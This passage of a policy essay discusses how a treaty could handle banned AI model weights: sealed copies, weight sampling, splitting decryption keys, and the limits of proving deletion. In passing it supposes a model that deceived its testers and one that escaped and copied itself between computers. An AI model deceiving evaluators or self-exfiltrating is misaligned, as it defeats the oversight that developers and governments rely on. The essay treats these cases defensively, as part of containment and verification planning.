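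Governments might prefer to keep a banned model if they expected to learn from it, for instance how it had deceived its testers. They wouldn't need an international vault to do so. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A treaty could require the same for banned models, with the copy encrypted and sealed. A developer or government that already planned to break the seal and use the model would have kept another copy before the sealing, and a vault wouldn't prevent that either. Custody adds protection mainly against a government that changes its mind later, and a split key would deal with much of that risk.

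Suppose the treaty body reports that a model helped its testers design a pathogen, and the developer replies that they tested the wrong file. If the developer produces its own copy, a hash can establish whether it is the right one, and a second team can repeat the test. Custody would guarantee that the file still existed. A treaty could get most of this benefit without custody by requiring that the dispute be decided against a developer that had lost its sealed copy.

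An AI developer that runs out of money may lose its security staff while its creditors look for something to sell. After the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, an American court approved the sale of its customers' data to a nonprofit led by one of its founders. Frontier model weights could attract less suitable buyers than that. The developer's home government is usually the best custodian, because it can act under its own law within days and already has secure places to store secrets. A treaty could require that government to block unsafe sales, and require developers to set money aside for guarding their models, as nuclear plant operators do for dismantling reactors. An international vault would be more useful to a small country with no secure site of its own.

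Custody of a **jointly built model** is the most convincing of the five uses, because no company loses control of something it built and each partner may fear the others more than it fears a common custodian. Custody would prevent any one partner from using the model alone, provided that none had copied it during training. It would not stop the partners' engineers from taking home what they had learned. The partners could get similar protection by guarding a data centre together, although that would be very close to custody if the treaty body ran the building.

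War or a coup might threaten the data centre where a dangerous model is stored. Sending the weights abroad would preserve them, but destroying the local copies would be safer if nobody needed the model again. If a model escaped and was copying itself between computers, defenders might want a captive copy to test countermeasures on. The developer would normally have one, along with the people who knew the model best, so sending investigators there would make more sense. Custody would help if the developer refused to cooperate or had lost control of its own systems. In either emergency, the vault, its staff and the legal authority for the transfer would have to exist beforehand. The MIRI treaty allows states to seize chip clusters as a last resort but does not settle what should happen to any weights stored with them.

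### Sealed copies and split samples

A sealed copy on the developer's premises could work as follows:

1. While the model is in use, the developer gives the treaty body a hash of the weights, and inspectors confirm that the serving machines are using the same file.
2. On the day of sealing, a computer that both sides have examined calculates the hash again.
3. The computer encrypts the file and writes it to several drives.
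4. Inspectors lock the drives in a container with a seal that nobody can remove without leaving traces. The developer guards the room.
5. Inspectors return regularly to check the seal and the condition of the drives.
6. If a new test is necessary, both sides open the container together, decrypt the file on guarded computers and compare the hash.

Nuclear inspectors already use seals routinely. Scher and colleagues quote an IAEA figure of more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. Libya's weapon designs were also placed under seal.

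Ageing drives could cause false alarms, because one wrong bit in a terabyte changes the file's hash and could make an honest developer appear to have cheated. The developer could instead divide the file into a million one-megabyte blocks and hash each one. A wrong bit would then affect only one block, which could be replaced with a copy from a spare drive. The list of hashes would take up only 32 megabytes.

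Chemical weapons inspectors preserve evidence in a comparable way. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, the inspected state may keep part of every sample or take a duplicate. If inspectors send a sample away, at least two approved laboratories must analyse it. A state that doubts the result can test its own sample.

A few grams of a chemical can identify it without being much use as a weapon, but a second copy of the weights is another complete model. A small sample of the weights would be closer to a chemical sample. A computer that both sides had examined could record 10,000 weights from randomly chosen positions and keep the positions secret from the developer. For a trillion-parameter model, that is one weight in 100 million, far too few to run anything. If a suspicious file turned up later, inspectors could compare its values at those positions with the recorded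 ones. Light retraining changes most weights only slightly, so inspectors might recognise a modified copy that a hash would miss. Someone could still evade the check by rearranging the model's internal units, which can be done without changing its behaviour.

Ten thousand weights would not be enough to test what the model can do. Inspectors would need the full sealed copy and a way to decrypt it that no single party controlled.

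### How to split a key

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way to split a secret in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Someone picks a random number from 0 to 10, here 3, and uses the rule

share = 7 + 3*x* (mod 11),

where "mod 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The holders receive the results for *x* = 1, 2 and 3:

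- The treaty body gets 10.
- The developer gets 13, which leaves 2.
- The developer's home government gets 16, which leaves 5.

Any two holders can work backwards from their shares. The treaty body and the developer know that the share went from 10 to 2 when *x* rose by one. The change is −8, which is the same as 3 when counting in elevens. They subtract 3 from the treaty body's 10 and get 7. The other two pairs get the same answer.

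The treaty body can't learn anything about the secret from its share alone. It knows that its share, 10, is the secret plus a random number. If the secret were 0, the random number would have been 10; if the secret were 1, it would have been 9; and so on. All 11 possible secrets fit the share equally well. More computing power would not help, because the share does not contain the information needed to choose between them.

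A real encryption key is a number with about 77 digits, so the arithmetic uses a prime much larger than 11. It makes sense to split the key rather than the weights because each share of a 32-byte key is about 32 bytes, while each share of a one-terabyte file would be a terabyte.

The number of shares required to open the file matters a great deal. In the example, the developer and its government could open it without the treaty body. Requiring all three shares would prevent that, but would also let the developer block every test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five holders each have a 10% chance of being corrupt and a separate 10% chance of losing or withholding their share.

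| Shares needed | Chance that corrupt holders can open the file | Chance that nobody can open it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Three of five looks like a sensible compromise, but only if the holders act independently. Three holders from allied governments might effectively be one.

Splitting the key protects the weights only in storage. To run the model, the holders have to combine their shares and decrypt the file, and whoever controls the computer they use may then be able to take a readable copy. Cryptographers can avoid assembling the whole key in one place, but decryption still produces readable weights. The holders therefore also need an enclave or a jointly guarded cluster.

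In principle, the holders could run the model without decrypting it. If each holder above doubles its share, the shares become 9, 4 and 10, and any two of them give 3, which is twice 7 when counting in elevens, so the holders have doubled the secret without learning it. A language model needs vast numbers of multiplications and additions, some of which require the holders' computers to exchange messages. In 2023, a system called PUMA took about five minutes to produce one token this way with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer would take about three and a half days. Zero-knowledge proofs were also far too slow for large models but became much faster in 2026, so this method may speed up too.

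### Can anyone prove deletion?

Deletion is the main alternative to keeping a banned model. A verifier can be fairly sure that a particular drive no longer contains the weights, most simply by watching someone shred it. Cryptographers have also devised tests that leave the drive usable. In these tests, the verifier fills the whole drive with random data, then asks for a hash of all that data combined with a fresh random number. Random data can't be compressed, so a one-terabyte drive that holds a terabyte of it has no room for anything else. The tests are unreliable if the drive has hidden capacity or can fetch the data from another machine.

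If a developer has always kept a model encrypted in storage, it can make every stored copy unreadable at once by destroying the key. This is more thorough than hunting for files because it also covers forgotten backups. But it doesn't affect readable copies in the memory of running machines, or files that someone saved without encryption. The verifier also can't know whether anyone wrote down the key.

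None of these methods proves that every copy is gone, because each applies only to known drives or known keys. Even an honest developer could miss a copy. If it has put a model on 1,000 machines and deletes each copy with 99.9% reliability, the chance that it deletes them all is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The Swiss government had far fewer copies of the Tinner papers to find and still overlooked 39 binders.

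Quantum physics allows a limited exception. In 2020 Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam published a method of encrypting a message in quantum particles so that the recipient can prove it has deleted the message unread. The method works because nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. It does not help with a model that a developer has already trained and run on ordinary computers, where copying is easy.

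Deletion and sole custody are therefore both vulnerable to an undisclosed copy. Deleting the known copies ends the risk that they will be stolen, but it also gives up any chance to study the model. Custody keeps that chance, but the risk of theft grows every year the vault holds the weights. A government that chose custody for a banned model would need a research plan that justified this risk and a date for destroying the model when the work was finished.
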